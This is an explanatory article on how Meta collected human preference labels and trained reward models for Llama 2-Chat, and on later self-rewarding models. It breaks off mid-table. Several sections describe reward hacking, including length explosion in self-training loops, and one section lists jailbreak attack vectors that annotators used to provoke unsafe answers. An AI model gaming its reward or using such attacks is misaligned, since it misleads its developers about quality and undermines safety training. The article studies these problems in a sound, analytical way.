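# Meta's human preference labels for Llama 2 and its later self-rewarding models

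## How chat models learn from preferences, and who did the work at Meta

Meta released Llama 2-Chat, a family of conversational language models, in July 2023. To train it, the company had people read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, more than a million times (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). In January 2024, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024, *Self-Rewarding Language Models*) started with Llama 2 and a few thousand human-made examples, had the model score its own answers, and trained it on the scores. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) followed in July, with a model that also evaluates its own judgments. Llama 3, which Meta described that same month, still learned from human comparisons, so the company had not replaced human judgment with machine judgment. The product models and the self-judging models came from different parts of the company.

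### From pretrained model to chat model

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. The resulting model can continue any text, but it won't necessarily answer a question. If it receives a request for a recipe, it may well continue with more requests for recipes.

The usual route from there to a chat model has three steps, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) laid out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* for InstructGPT, OpenAI's tuned version of GPT-3. The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers, and trained GPT-3 to reproduce them, using about 13,000 prompts. In the second step, the contractors ranked answers that the models had produced, between four and nine at a time. A ranking of nine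 answers yields 36 comparisons, each recording which of two answers to the same prompt a judge preferred. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any single answer a score. In the third step, the chat model wrote answers to a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) made small, limited changes to the chat model to raise its scores. This step needed no new human labels, because the reward model can score any number of answers.

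Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on human comparisons, then uses that model to train a language model. OpenAI's labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, trained this way, to those of the original GPT-3, which has over a hundred times as many parameters.

The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with its last layer swapped for one that puts out a single number. It learns by minimising a ranking loss over the comparisons:

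$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Here $r_{\text{chosen}}$ is the score of the answer the judge preferred, $r_{\text{rejected}}$ is the score of the other answer, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69, the same as for a random guess. If the chosen answer scores one point higher, $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73 and the loss falls to about 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the reward model has ranked the pair wrongly and the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing, and a single reward of 4.2 has no meaning on its own.

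The formula rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests, in which the chance that a judge prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two answers' hidden scores. In practice, OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on preferences from four-fifths of the labellers, and the models predicted the remaining fifth's preferred answers 69.6% of the time. A comparison is fairly weak evidence of quality when the two answers are close.

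A reward model is therefore an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, and a chat model trained hard enough against it will learn to exploit its errors. This is called reward hacking, and it means that the reward goes up but the quality of the answers does not. Touvron and colleagues describe it as the chat model exploiting weaknesses in the reward and inflating its score "despite performing less well". To limit this, OpenAI used a penalty that grows as the chat model moves away from its SFT version. Meta's group also kept collecting new comparisons on answers from the latest model, because a reward model is less accurate on kinds of answer it was not trained on.

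### Direct preference optimization

PPO-based RLHF is awkward to run because it needs several models at once and has to generate new text throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) how to train on comparisons without a reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. Both the self-rewarding and the meta-rewarding researchers used DPO.

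The derivation starts from the goal that RLHF already has. For prompts $x$, find the model $\pi$ whose answers $y$ earn a high reward $r(x,y)$ while staying near a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. On paper this problem has an exact solution:

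$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

In words: take the probability the reference model gives each answer, multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which makes the solution impractical to use directly. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation around and solved it for the reward instead:

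$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The ranking loss needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is identical for both answers, so it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)$$

The chosen answer is $y_w$ and the rejected answer is $y_l$ (for winner and loser). For any answer $y$ to the prompt $x$, $\rho(y)$ is the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model. As before, $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The two models are normally identical at the start, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is again 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the value Yuan and colleagues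 used, and training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, the expression in brackets is about 0.14 and the loss is about 0.63.

DPO needs no separate reward model because the ratio between the current model's probability for an answer and the reference model's probability serves as the reward. Fitting this ratio to the comparisons also trains the chat model. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO performed at least as well as PPO in experiments on sentiment control, summarization and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

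DPO still needs comparisons, but their source is easy to change because the loss takes in pairs of answers and has no term for who or what ranked them. A fixed set of pairs becomes less useful as the model comes to differ more from whatever wrote them. Iterative DPO addresses this by repeating the procedure with new pairs generated by the latest model. Each round's pairs must then be judged, which is expensive when people do it.

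### Models as judges

Researchers were already using comparisons made by models, known as AI feedback, before 2024. In December 2022 Anthropic's paper on Constitutional AI described a model that criticised and revised its own answers against a list of written principles. Model-made comparisons then replaced human labels for harmlessness, though people still supplied the labels for helpfulness. In September 2023 Google researchers reported that reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) gave results about as good as training on human comparisons in tasks such as summarization. Yuan and colleagues replaced the fixed judge with the model being trained, so each round of training changes how the model judges as well as how it answers.

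They used a judging technique called LLM-as-a-judge, a name from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). A developer gives a language model the question, one or two answers and a rubric (the written scoring instructions), and the model writes a short justification followed by a score or a verdict. This is more flexible than a reward model because the developer can change the criteria by editing the rubric, and can also read the justification. It is also cheap and agrees with human opinion fairly well. *InspectorRAGet* (2024), which reanalysed the MT-Bench judgments, gives the original finding as over 80% agreement between GPT-4 and human evaluation.

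The same 2023 paper described how such judges go wrong. To test for position bias, the researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which gave pairs of similar quality, and had Claude-v1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge the pairs. The order of the answers strongly affected all three models' judgments, and most favoured whichever answer came first. The common remedy is to ask the judge twice, with the order reversed the second time. The researchers had too little data to determine whether judges favour their own writing, but *InspectorRAGet* later found that GPT-4 slightly preferred its own answers.

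Length bias, which the 2023 paper calls verbosity bias, is a judge's tendency to prefer longer answers regardless of quality. It matters most for self-training. People may have this bias too. In the MT-Bench data, *InspectorRAGet* found that answer length correlated strongly with win rate for both human annotators and model judges, though some of that correlation may arise because longer answers can contain more information. The problem has persisted as models have improved. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that the bias varies between model families, so a correction tuned on one provider's judge may not work on another's.

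Length bias distorts the ranking in a one-off evaluation, but it compounds in a training loop. The judge scores longer answers higher, DPO makes such answers more likely, and the next round begins with longer candidates. This is also reward hacking, with a judge in place of the reward model. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* calls the growth in length "length explosion" and traces it to the rule of taking the highest-scored answer as chosen and the lowest-scored as rejected.

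### AlpacaEval 2

Most of the results on self-judging models come from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that also relies on a model as the judge. It has 805 prompts, mostly everyday chatbot requests. The tested model answers every prompt, and GPT-4 compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The score is the win rate, the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. A score of 50% means parity with GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4.

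Because GPT-4 also has a length bias, the benchmark's developers added a length-controlled win rate in 2024. They fit a statistical model that predicts the judge's preference from several factors, including the difference in length, and then use it to estimate the win rate if that difference were zero. In the meta-rewarding experiments, the model's answers averaged 2,064 characters after the third round of training, and its raw win rate was 37.2%, compared with a length-controlled rate of 35.5%. After the fourth round, the answers were a little shorter, and both rates were 39.4% or just above.

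The correction adjusts only for length. If GPT-4 favours a confident tone or tidy formatting, and the judge inside the training loop does too, a model can raise its benchmark score by adopting that style. AlpacaEval 2 is also a poor measure of safety, one of the two qualities Meta's human labellers assessed.

### GenAI and FAIR

The Llama 2 paper is signed "GenAI, Meta". The self-rewarding paper lists Meta and New York University but doesn't name a group within Meta. The meta-rewarding paper lists Meta FAIR, the University of California, Berkeley, and New York University.

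FAIR, short for Fundamental AI Research, is the older group. Mark Zuckerberg and the computer scientist Yann LeCun founded it in 2013 to do open, long-range research. Meta (2022) says it moved FAIR into the research arm of Reality Labs, its virtual and augmented reality division, in June 2022 without changing FAIR's mission. GenAI dates from February 2023. Axios reported in *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products* (2023) that Zuckerberg was creating a product group for generative AI under Ahmad Al-Dahle, who would report to the chief product officer, Chris Cox, and that researchers on longer-term work would stay outside it. Goldman (2024) writes in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* that Zuckerberg drew the new team from across the company, including FAIR.

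That mixed staffing probably explains why accounts differ over who built Llama 2. Goldman (2025) credits FAIR and its head, Joelle Pineau, in *Meta’s AI research lab is ‘dying a slow death,’ some insiders say*. Kahn (2024) credits GenAI in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent*, as does LeCun in a post that appears in The Decoder's *Meta AI's Yann LeCun says he played only an indirect role*. The Llama 2 paper is signed by GenAI, so the formal credit is GenAI's, but some of the same people worked in both groups. Hugo Touvron is the first-named author of both the original Llama paper, which came out of FAIR, and the Llama 2 paper.

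In January 2024, the month of the self-rewarding paper, Zuckerberg reorganised again. Kahn called it a merger of GenAI and FAIR, but Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg is the latest billionaire* quotes Zuckerberg as saying he would bring them "closer together". LeCun and Pineau began reporting to Cox, as Al-Dahle already did, and FAIR kept its name and its separate research. The two groups still had different jobs. GenAI had to ship models that hundreds of millions of people would use, while FAIR could publish a method that worked on one benchmark without taking it further. A difference between a GenAI paper and a FAIR paper is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that Meta had changed its mind about human labels.

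The arrangement lasted until 2025. In May, Meta split its product work into an AI products team and an AGI Foundations unit responsible for Llama, while FAIR remained separate, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). A month later, according to an internal memo obtained by Fortune (2025), Zuckerberg placed both teams and FAIR in a new organisation called Meta Superintelligence Labs. He appointed Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data-labelling company Scale AI, to lead Meta's AI work.

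## How Meta collected 1.4 million human comparisons in 2023

When Meta started on Llama 2 in early 2023, OpenAI had published its labelling figures for InstructGPT but not for ChatGPT, the product Meta wanted to match. Thomas Scialom, who led the Llama 2 work, told Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, that his team didn't know whether it needed 100,000 annotations, a million or ten million. With a budget "in millions of dollars", he could pay annotators to write prompts and ideal answers, for SFT, or to write prompts and compare two answers from a model, for RLHF. His first instinct was to buy 100,000 more written answers, plus a few comparisons because everyone else was collecting them. By July the team had 27,540 written answers and 1,418,091 comparisons.

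### Why the team stopped at 27,540 written answers

Touvron and colleagues began supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with public instruction data. They found much of the third-party data too uniform and too low in quality for training a dialogue model, so they set aside millions of examples and had vendors' annotators write several thousand better ones, which notably improved results. They also found that data from different vendors could produce markedly different models. Annotators had to write informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless responses, and put harmlessness first when it conflicted with the other goals. Content managers then reviewed the work, fixed small errors, and sent back anything that needed major changes.

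To check quality, the team compared human answers with those of the model it had just fine-tuned on 180 examples, and found the model's answers "often competitive". The check was small, and Touvron and colleagues give no scores for it, so this is the team's opinion of its own model, but it led the team to shift budget to comparisons. Scialom told Latent Space that a few weeks in, the model beat the human answer most of the time. He first suspected bad annotators, then looked at the answers and decided that the model was simply good. Similarly, after a few thousand written safety examples, the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's, and the team switched entirely to comparisons.

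Touvron and colleagues generalize from this experience under the heading "Beyond Human Supervision". Many of them had at first preferred written answers because these give the model a target for every token, while a comparison only shows which of two answers won. But even good annotators write some poor answers, and SFT trains the model to imitate those too. Imitation also can't teach the model to write better than the best annotators.

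By this argument, comparisons ease both problems. People probably differ less when they choose between answers than when they write them, so the reward model soon learns to score the worst answers low, and training makes such answers rarer. The model will also sometimes write an answer that no annotator would have written, but an annotator can still see that it is better. Touvron and colleagues compare this to judging art without being an artist. Scialom says he can't write a haiku about language models but can judge between two.

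Meta's direct evidence that RLHF improves writing is a chart in which low-scoring answers become less common as Llama 2-Chat moves from SFT through successive rounds of RLHF. But the scores come from Meta's own reward model, so the chart could reflect reward hacking instead of better writing. The argument also depends on judging being easier than writing. That is plausible for haiku but less so for a long program or a medical answer, where someone who couldn't write a correct one may also miss the mistake.

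As the team expected, model-written answers have since largely replaced human ones in SFT, according to Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Lambert, who built the RLHF team at the AI company Hugging Face, reports a more mixed picture for comparisons. The team's argument could also apply to model judges. The notes to Scialom's Latent Space interview suggest that models, too, may be better at classifying text by quality than at writing it, which self-rewarding methods depend on.

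### One comparison, step by step

An annotator wrote a prompt and received one answer from each of two model variants. The team also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. Both measures made the answers differ more. Two near-identical answers would have taken just as long to read and been of little use for training the reward model.

The annotator then had to choose one answer and grade the preference as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better", or "negligibly better/unsure". There was no option to declare a tie, so the last grade was the closest to one. Meta later used the grades to set how far apart its reward models' scores for the two answers should be.

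Meta chose to collect comparisons between pairs of responses rather than longer rankings like OpenAI's, mainly because pairs allowed a greater variety of prompts. All the comparisons from one ranking concern the same prompt.

Most of the data came from conversations with several turns. Lambert explains that when annotators give a preference at every turn, the conversation normally continues from the chosen answer, so one conversation can supply several comparisons. He also asks, crediting the question to John Schulman, whether the person who writes the prompt should also judge the answers. Someone whose question expresses their own view may favour the answer that agrees with it. Meta's protocol gave both jobs to the same person. Splitting the jobs is difficult in a live conversation, because the second turn can't start until somebody has judged the first.

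Annotators worked on helpfulness and safety in separate tasks, with different guidelines for each. Detailed instructions for making a bomb, for example, might count as helpful because they give users what they asked for, but they are unsafe. Separating the tasks meant that no annotator had to weigh one quality against the other.

### Fourteen weekly batches

The labels arrived weekly, and with each batch the team could train better reward models, use them to train a better Llama 2-Chat, and have annotators compare answers from the new version. Touvron and colleagues considered it important to collect these labels before each new round of tuning. A reward model trained only on an early model's mistakes has little basis for ranking two fluent answers from a later one.

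The arrangement also let the team check whether a new model improved on the previous one, by having annotators compare an answer from each as part of their ordinary work.

It also means that labels become less useful over time. In *RLHF 201*, a Latent Space interview, Lambert says the first batch isn't really useful for training by the time the fifth arrives, though he adds that nobody really knows how fast the value falls. Meta still trained its final helpfulness reward model on all of its helpfulness data, including the older labels.

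| Batch | Comparisons | Average turns per conversation | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5,561 | 4.4 | 159 |
| 2 | 17,072 | 4.0 | 171 |
| 3 | 30,146 | 3.9 | 196 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 3.9 | 183 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 3.7 | 163 |
| 6 | 57,746 | 4.1 | 198 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 3.9 | 210 |
| 8 | 95,235 | 3.6 | 212 |
| 9 | 127,235 | 3.6 | 215 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 3.7 | 230 |
| 11 | 136,868 | 3.8 | 251 |
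| 12 | 181,293 | 3.9 | 251 |
| 13 | 210,881 | 4.2 | 256 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 4.3 | 259 |
| **Total** | **1,418,091** | **3.9** | **234** |

The last three batches hold 45% of all the comparisons. Touvron and colleagues attribute the growth to more annotators joining and to people getting faster with practice. They also asked annotators for simple prompts at first and harder ones later, and deliberately collected more long conversations.

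The average answer was more than 60% longer in the last batch than in the first. Harder prompts may explain some of the increase. But annotators who preferred longer answers would also have produced it, because each new model learned from their earlier choices. The batch averages don't show how much each cause contributed.

As the models improved, annotators found it harder to choose between responses. Over the fourteen batches, the share of pairs they marked "negligibly better/unsure" rose sharply, and the share marked "significantly better" fell. The largest batches also had the most near-ties, which the finished reward models ranked only slightly better than chance. Many of the 1.4 million comparisons therefore record only a weak preference or none.

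It was still far larger than the public datasets of the time. Meta's team set its collection beside several of them, including these from Anthropic and OpenAI:

| Dataset | Comparisons | Average turns | Average tokens per example |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic Helpful | 122,387 | 3.0 | 252 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 43,966 | 3.0 | 153 |
| OpenAI Summarize | 176,625 | 1.0 | 371 |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 13,333 | 1.0 | 237 |
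| Meta (helpfulness and safety) | 1,418,091 | 3.9 | 799 |

Meta had about four times as many comparisons as the other four datasets combined, and its examples (the conversation so far plus one answer) were at least twice as long. The only public dataset close to it in size has about 1.04 million comparisons, drawn from single-turn forum data on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

### The safety comparisons

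For safety, the annotator wrote a prompt designed to get an unsafe answer out of the model and then chose the safer of the two replies. Touvron and colleagues organised these prompts by risk category and attack vector. The risk category was the topic, which could be illicit and criminal activities, hateful and harmful activities (including self-harm and eating disorders), or unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine, money and law. The attack vector was the technique. Annotators could appeal to false authority, build a question on a false premise, misspell words, use metaphor, ask the model to play a role, or write in a language other than English. For example, a prompt might ask for help with a theft as part of a role play.

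The guidelines also defined a good reply as one that deals with any immediate danger first, then explains the risks, then offers further information if possible. The team revised the guidelines as it identified new risks.

Each safety comparison also carried a label for whether the answers were safe:

- In 18% of the safety data, the chosen answer was safe and the other was not.
- In 47%, both answers were safe.
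- In 35%, both were unsafe.

In the fourth possible combination, the annotator prefers the unsafe answer to the safe one. Meta excluded all such pairs on the assumption that people would prefer the safer answer anyway, but the excluded pairs were evidence against that assumption. Some were presumably mistakes, and others may have been cases where the safe answer was a useless refusal. Touvron and colleagues don't say how many pairs they excluded, so the dataset can't show how often annotators preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

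A different weakness affects the 35% of pairs with two unsafe answers, where the "chosen" answer is only the less bad one. In the Latent Space interview, Lambert says his team at Hugging Face had the same problem. So many pairs consisted of two bad answers that the team didn't know whether it could use the data.

### Who the annotators were

Candidates had to pass four tests. The first took 50 minutes and covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, with a pass mark of 90% on the opening part. The second had 42 questions covering sensitive topics, answer ranking and answer writing, and candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers. In the third, they graded and ranked answers in 31 questions that Meta's team had already completed, and passed if they matched the team's preferences on more than 26. In the last test, they wrote answers to at least six of 18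 prompts, and Meta's staff marked them.

Two of these tests measure agreement with Meta, which is sensible quality control because a company needs its annotators to apply its guidelines. But Meta therefore selected the people who supplied the dataset's "human preferences" partly because they already ranked answers as its own staff did. They should agree with each other more than members of the public would.

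Touvron and colleagues don't report how many people passed Meta's annotator tests, where they lived or what they earned. Such omissions are common. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed the public documentation of six model families, including Llama, and found that developers mostly explain how they collect preferences but say little about how they select and train annotators or how annotators' backgrounds might affect the data. Meta's description of its tests is unusually detailed by comparison.

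### How far people agreed

Touvron and colleagues report rater agreement for their evaluations of the finished models, but give no overall figure for the 1.4 million training comparisons. Three people rated each item in the evaluations. For helpfulness, they saw answers from two models side by side and rated their preference on a seven-point scale, from one answer being much better to the other being much better. The team measured agreement with Gwet's AC2, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly.

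Agreement between raters on helpfulness, measured by Gwet's AC2, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 depending on which models they were comparing. It was near the bottom of that range for closely matched models, such as the largest Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT, and near the top when one model was clearly better. Agreement was probably also near the bottom for the later batches of training comparisons, which included many near-ties.

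For safety, average agreement between raters on Llama 2-Chat's answers was 0.92. Their task was easier, though, because they scored one answer at a time against a written definition of a violation. Llama 2-Chat rarely committed one, so most of the time they were agreeing that an acceptable answer was acceptable. Agreement was lower for models with more violations, such as Vicuna, and ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 across all batches. The 0.92 therefore doesn't show how well annotators agreed on the safety comparisons used in training, where they were trying to provoke bad answers and often had to choose between two of them.

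Disagreement between annotators is usually treated as noise, meaning mistakes that will average out with enough labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this view in *Diverging Preferences*, using two public datasets that kept each annotator's judgments. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. After setting aside cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, they found that annotators preferred different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

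They then read samples of these pairs to work out why people had disagreed, and sorted the reasons into ten categories. A pair could fall into more than one. Length was the most common reason, present in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Formatting played a part in 20% and 32%, and prompts with more than one reasonable reading in 20% and 22%. Errors in the answers, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, appeared in 14% and 24%. More than three-quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt.

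Annotators as a group may lean towards longer answers while individuals disagree sharply about how long an answer should be. A reward model trained in the usual way loses information about this disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that such models favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators were split as when they agreed, even if the training data included every annotator's vote. More labels of the same kind would reduce the effect of careless mistakes but would not fix this problem.

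In Meta's own evaluation, Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT both answered some factual questions correctly, and annotators preferred Llama 2-Chat's answers because of their style.

### What the labels cost, and whether anyone else has them

Meta hasn't published the cost. Scialom's "millions of dollars" is the closest to an official figure, and it covered written answers as well as comparisons.

The best-known outside estimate of the cost is Lambert's. In his first post on the Llama 2 paper, he assumed that Meta had paid data vendors roughly the market rate and estimated $20–25 million. Within days, in Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up* (2023), he wrote that he had confused prompts with turns, and lowered the figure to about $8 million, within a total project cost of $20–45 million. He later told Latent Space that about 1.5 million data points might represent only 400,000 prompts, since each turn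 of a conversation counts separately, and gave a range of $6–8 million, "if not more". His arithmetic is loose, since dividing $20 million by four turns per prompt gives $5 million rather than $8 million. At $8 million, each comparison would have cost about $5.60.

The blog post *The Economics of Alignment* estimates that a million comparisons cost $300,000 to $670,000. It multiplies the number of pairs by a price of 30 to 67 cents, the upper figure coming from a 2024 paper by Lee and colleagues, and leaves out management and quality control. This estimate is probably too low for Meta's data, because the average example ran to about 800 tokens, or some 600 words, and the annotator also had to read a second answer and write the prompt. Scialom's budget fits Lambert's estimate better than this one. Lambert puts a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000 for six weeks of deliveries,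 with much of the early material likely to be thrown away.

Meta released the weights of Llama 2-Chat but not the comparisons. Lambert saw no sign of a dataset release in July 2023, and he writes in his book that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He notes that vendors' standard contracts often forbid buyers to publish the data they buy, though it is not public whether Meta's contracts did. The largest recent releases he knows of are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, less than 1% of Meta's total.

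Lambert guessed to Latent Space that 20–40% of Meta's data would have been useful to outsiders if Meta had released it. But they could have checked how often Meta's annotators chose the longer answer. Lambert writes that without data of this kind, many teams new to RLHF skip human comparisons and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models.

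## The two reward models and the training of Llama 2-Chat

Meta's annotators judged helpfulness and safety in separate tasks, and the team built a separate reward model for each. To illustrate why, Touvron and colleagues scored two answers with both models on a scale from 0 to 1. One answer explained step by step how the organisers of a Ponzi scheme set it up, and scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. The other refused to help someone sell customers cars that don't run, and scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety.

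A single reward model would have to score each of these answers with one number. It would have to distinguish ordinary questions from attempts to draw out something harmful, as well as identify the better answer. Touvron and colleagues expected the task to be easier with two models.

### Building the reward models

Both reward models started from checkpoints (saved copies) of the chat model, so that each had the same knowledge as the model it would score. Otherwise, a reward model that lacked a relevant fact might give a high score to a false claim stated confidently.

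Meta trained the helpfulness model on all of its helpfulness comparisons, plus an equal amount of data from its safety comparisons and the public datasets. It trained the safety model on all of its safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness data, with helpfulness comparisons making up the remaining 10%. That 10% was especially useful for pairs in which both answers were safe. Meta had first used the public data as a stopgap while it collected its own labels. It kept the public data in the mix because it did no visible harm and might make the reward models harder to exploit.

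The ordinary ranking loss treats every comparison alike, whether the annotator marked the chosen answer "significantly better" or could hardly tell the two apart. Meta's team used the annotators' grades by subtracting a margin, $m$, from the gap between the scores:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

They tried two sets of margins:

| Annotator's grade | Small margin | Large margin |
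|---|---:|---:|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 |
| Negligibly better/unsure | 0 | 0 |

If the chosen answer scores one point more than the rejected one, the loss without a margin is 0.31. With a margin of 1, the expression in brackets falls to zero and the loss rises to 0.69, so the reward model has to widen the gap to two points to bring the loss back to 0.31. With a margin of 3, a one-point gap gives a loss of 2.13.

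The margin helped only a little. Average accuracy on Meta's helpfulness test was 62.5% without it, 63.0% with the small version and 62.9% with the large one. The large margin raised accuracy on "significantly better" pairs from 79.1% to 80.7% but lowered it slightly on near-ties. It also pushed scores towards the extremes, which could cause problems during PPO training because PPO is sensitive to how rewards are distributed.

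The safety model's loss had an extra term that trained the model to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. The ranking loss can't do this reliably on its own because it depends only on the gap between two scores. With the extra term, the share of unsafe answers that scored below 0.5 rose from 73.0% to 90.4%, while ranking accuracy rose by less than one percentage point.

### How often the reward models agreed with people

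The team held out 1,000 comparisons from each weekly batch for testing. The helpfulness model gave the higher score to the annotator's choice in 63.2% of the helpfulness pairs, and the safety model did so in 64.5% of the safety pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

GPT-4, given a one-line instruction to choose the better of two answers, reached 58.6% on helpfulness and 58.1% on safety, about five or six points behind Meta's models. Meta's models had the advantage of training on the same annotators' judgments of the same chat model's answers. Two public reward models without that advantage, SteamSHP-XL and Open Assistant's, did worse than GPT-4 on both tests, so by mid-2023 a general-purpose model could already judge these answers better than some models built for judging.

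Accuracy depended heavily on how different the two answers were:

| Reward model and test | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better/unsure | All pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Helpfulness model, helpfulness test | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
| Safety model, helpfulness test | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% | 56.2% |
| Safety model, safety test | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
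| Helpfulness model, safety test | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% | 62.8% |

Touvron and colleagues argue that the clear-cut pairs matter most for improving the chat model. The safety model ranked answers correctly 94.3% of the time when one was safe and the other was not, but only 56.9% of the time when both were safe and 59.9% when both were unsafe.

On the safety test, the helpfulness model came within two points of the safety model, perhaps because its training data included safety comparisons. The safety model did badly on helpfulness. Average accuracy alone is a fairly weak reason to have a separate safety model. The safety model was useful mainly because it was better at detecting clearly unsafe answers and produced a score to which the team could apply a cut-off.

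The team also trained reward models of several sizes as new data arrived each week. Larger models and more data both improved accuracy, which had not levelled off, so further labels would probably have helped. Touvron and colleagues claim that, other things being equal, improving the reward model directly improves the chat model. That is true only while the chat model isn't exploiting the reward model's errors. To check for this, they also scored answers with a more general reward model trained on public data, and saw no sign that the two measures were diverging.

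### From V1 to V5

As the reward models improved, the team trained five versions of the chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Until V4, the team used only rejection sampling. The latest 70-billion-parameter model generated several answers to each prompt, the best available reward model scored them, and the team fine-tuned on the highest-scoring answer as though an annotator had written it.

The potential improvement from this depends on how far the best answer in the sample scores above the median. Drawing more answers raises the best score but not the median, so the potential gain grows with the size of the sample. For an RLHF version of the model, temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3 gave the highest top scores when the team drew between 10 and 100 answers. The best temperature changed during training, so the team had to keep readjusting it.

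Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated answers for rejection sampling. Meta trained the smaller models on the larger model's selected answers, which is a form of distillation.

V3 was worse than earlier versions at some tasks, such as writing rhyming lines in poems. Until then, the team had trained each version only on answers from the version immediately before it. For later versions, they added the best answers from all earlier rounds. Touvron and colleagues say that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but they give no figures, and they found the regression by reading outputs. The regression is still a useful early example of how a model can lose skills when it trains repeatedly on its own recent answers, even with a reward model picking the best ones.

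After V4, the team added PPO, starting from the rejection-sampling checkpoint. Rejection sampling draws many answers per prompt from a fixed model, then trains on the best ones. PPO draws one answer per prompt, updates the model, and draws the next answers from the updated model. Meta's team repeated rejection sampling with a new model each round, which made the difference smaller in practice. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) treats these repeated rounds and the two reward models as Llama 2's main departures from InstructGPT's single pass.

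Llama 2-Chat was therefore already training on its own outputs six months before the self-rewarding paper. Reward models that had begun as copies of the chat model chose among its answers, and the chat model itself had no part in the choice. Human comparisons influenced the training through these reward models, which the team kept retraining on new labels.

Early RLHF versions stopped following an instruction such as "act as Napoleon" after a few turns. The team again used the model's own text to fix this, in a method called Ghost Attention. They attached the instruction to every user message, had the model generate answers, and then fine-tuned it on those answers with the instruction left only in the first message. When asked about a persona or hobby set at the start, the model without this training referred to it correctly 10% of the time by the fourth turn and never by the sixth. With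 the training, it did so every time up to turn 20, where the test ended.

### The combined reward

PPO needs one reward for each answer, so the team had to put the two scores back together. It tagged prompts that might draw out unsafe answers and used this rule, where $R_s$ is the safety score and $R_h$ the helpfulness score:

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

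For the Ponzi answer and the refusal about the cars, the rule gives the following rewards:

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | If the prompt is tagged | If it is not |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
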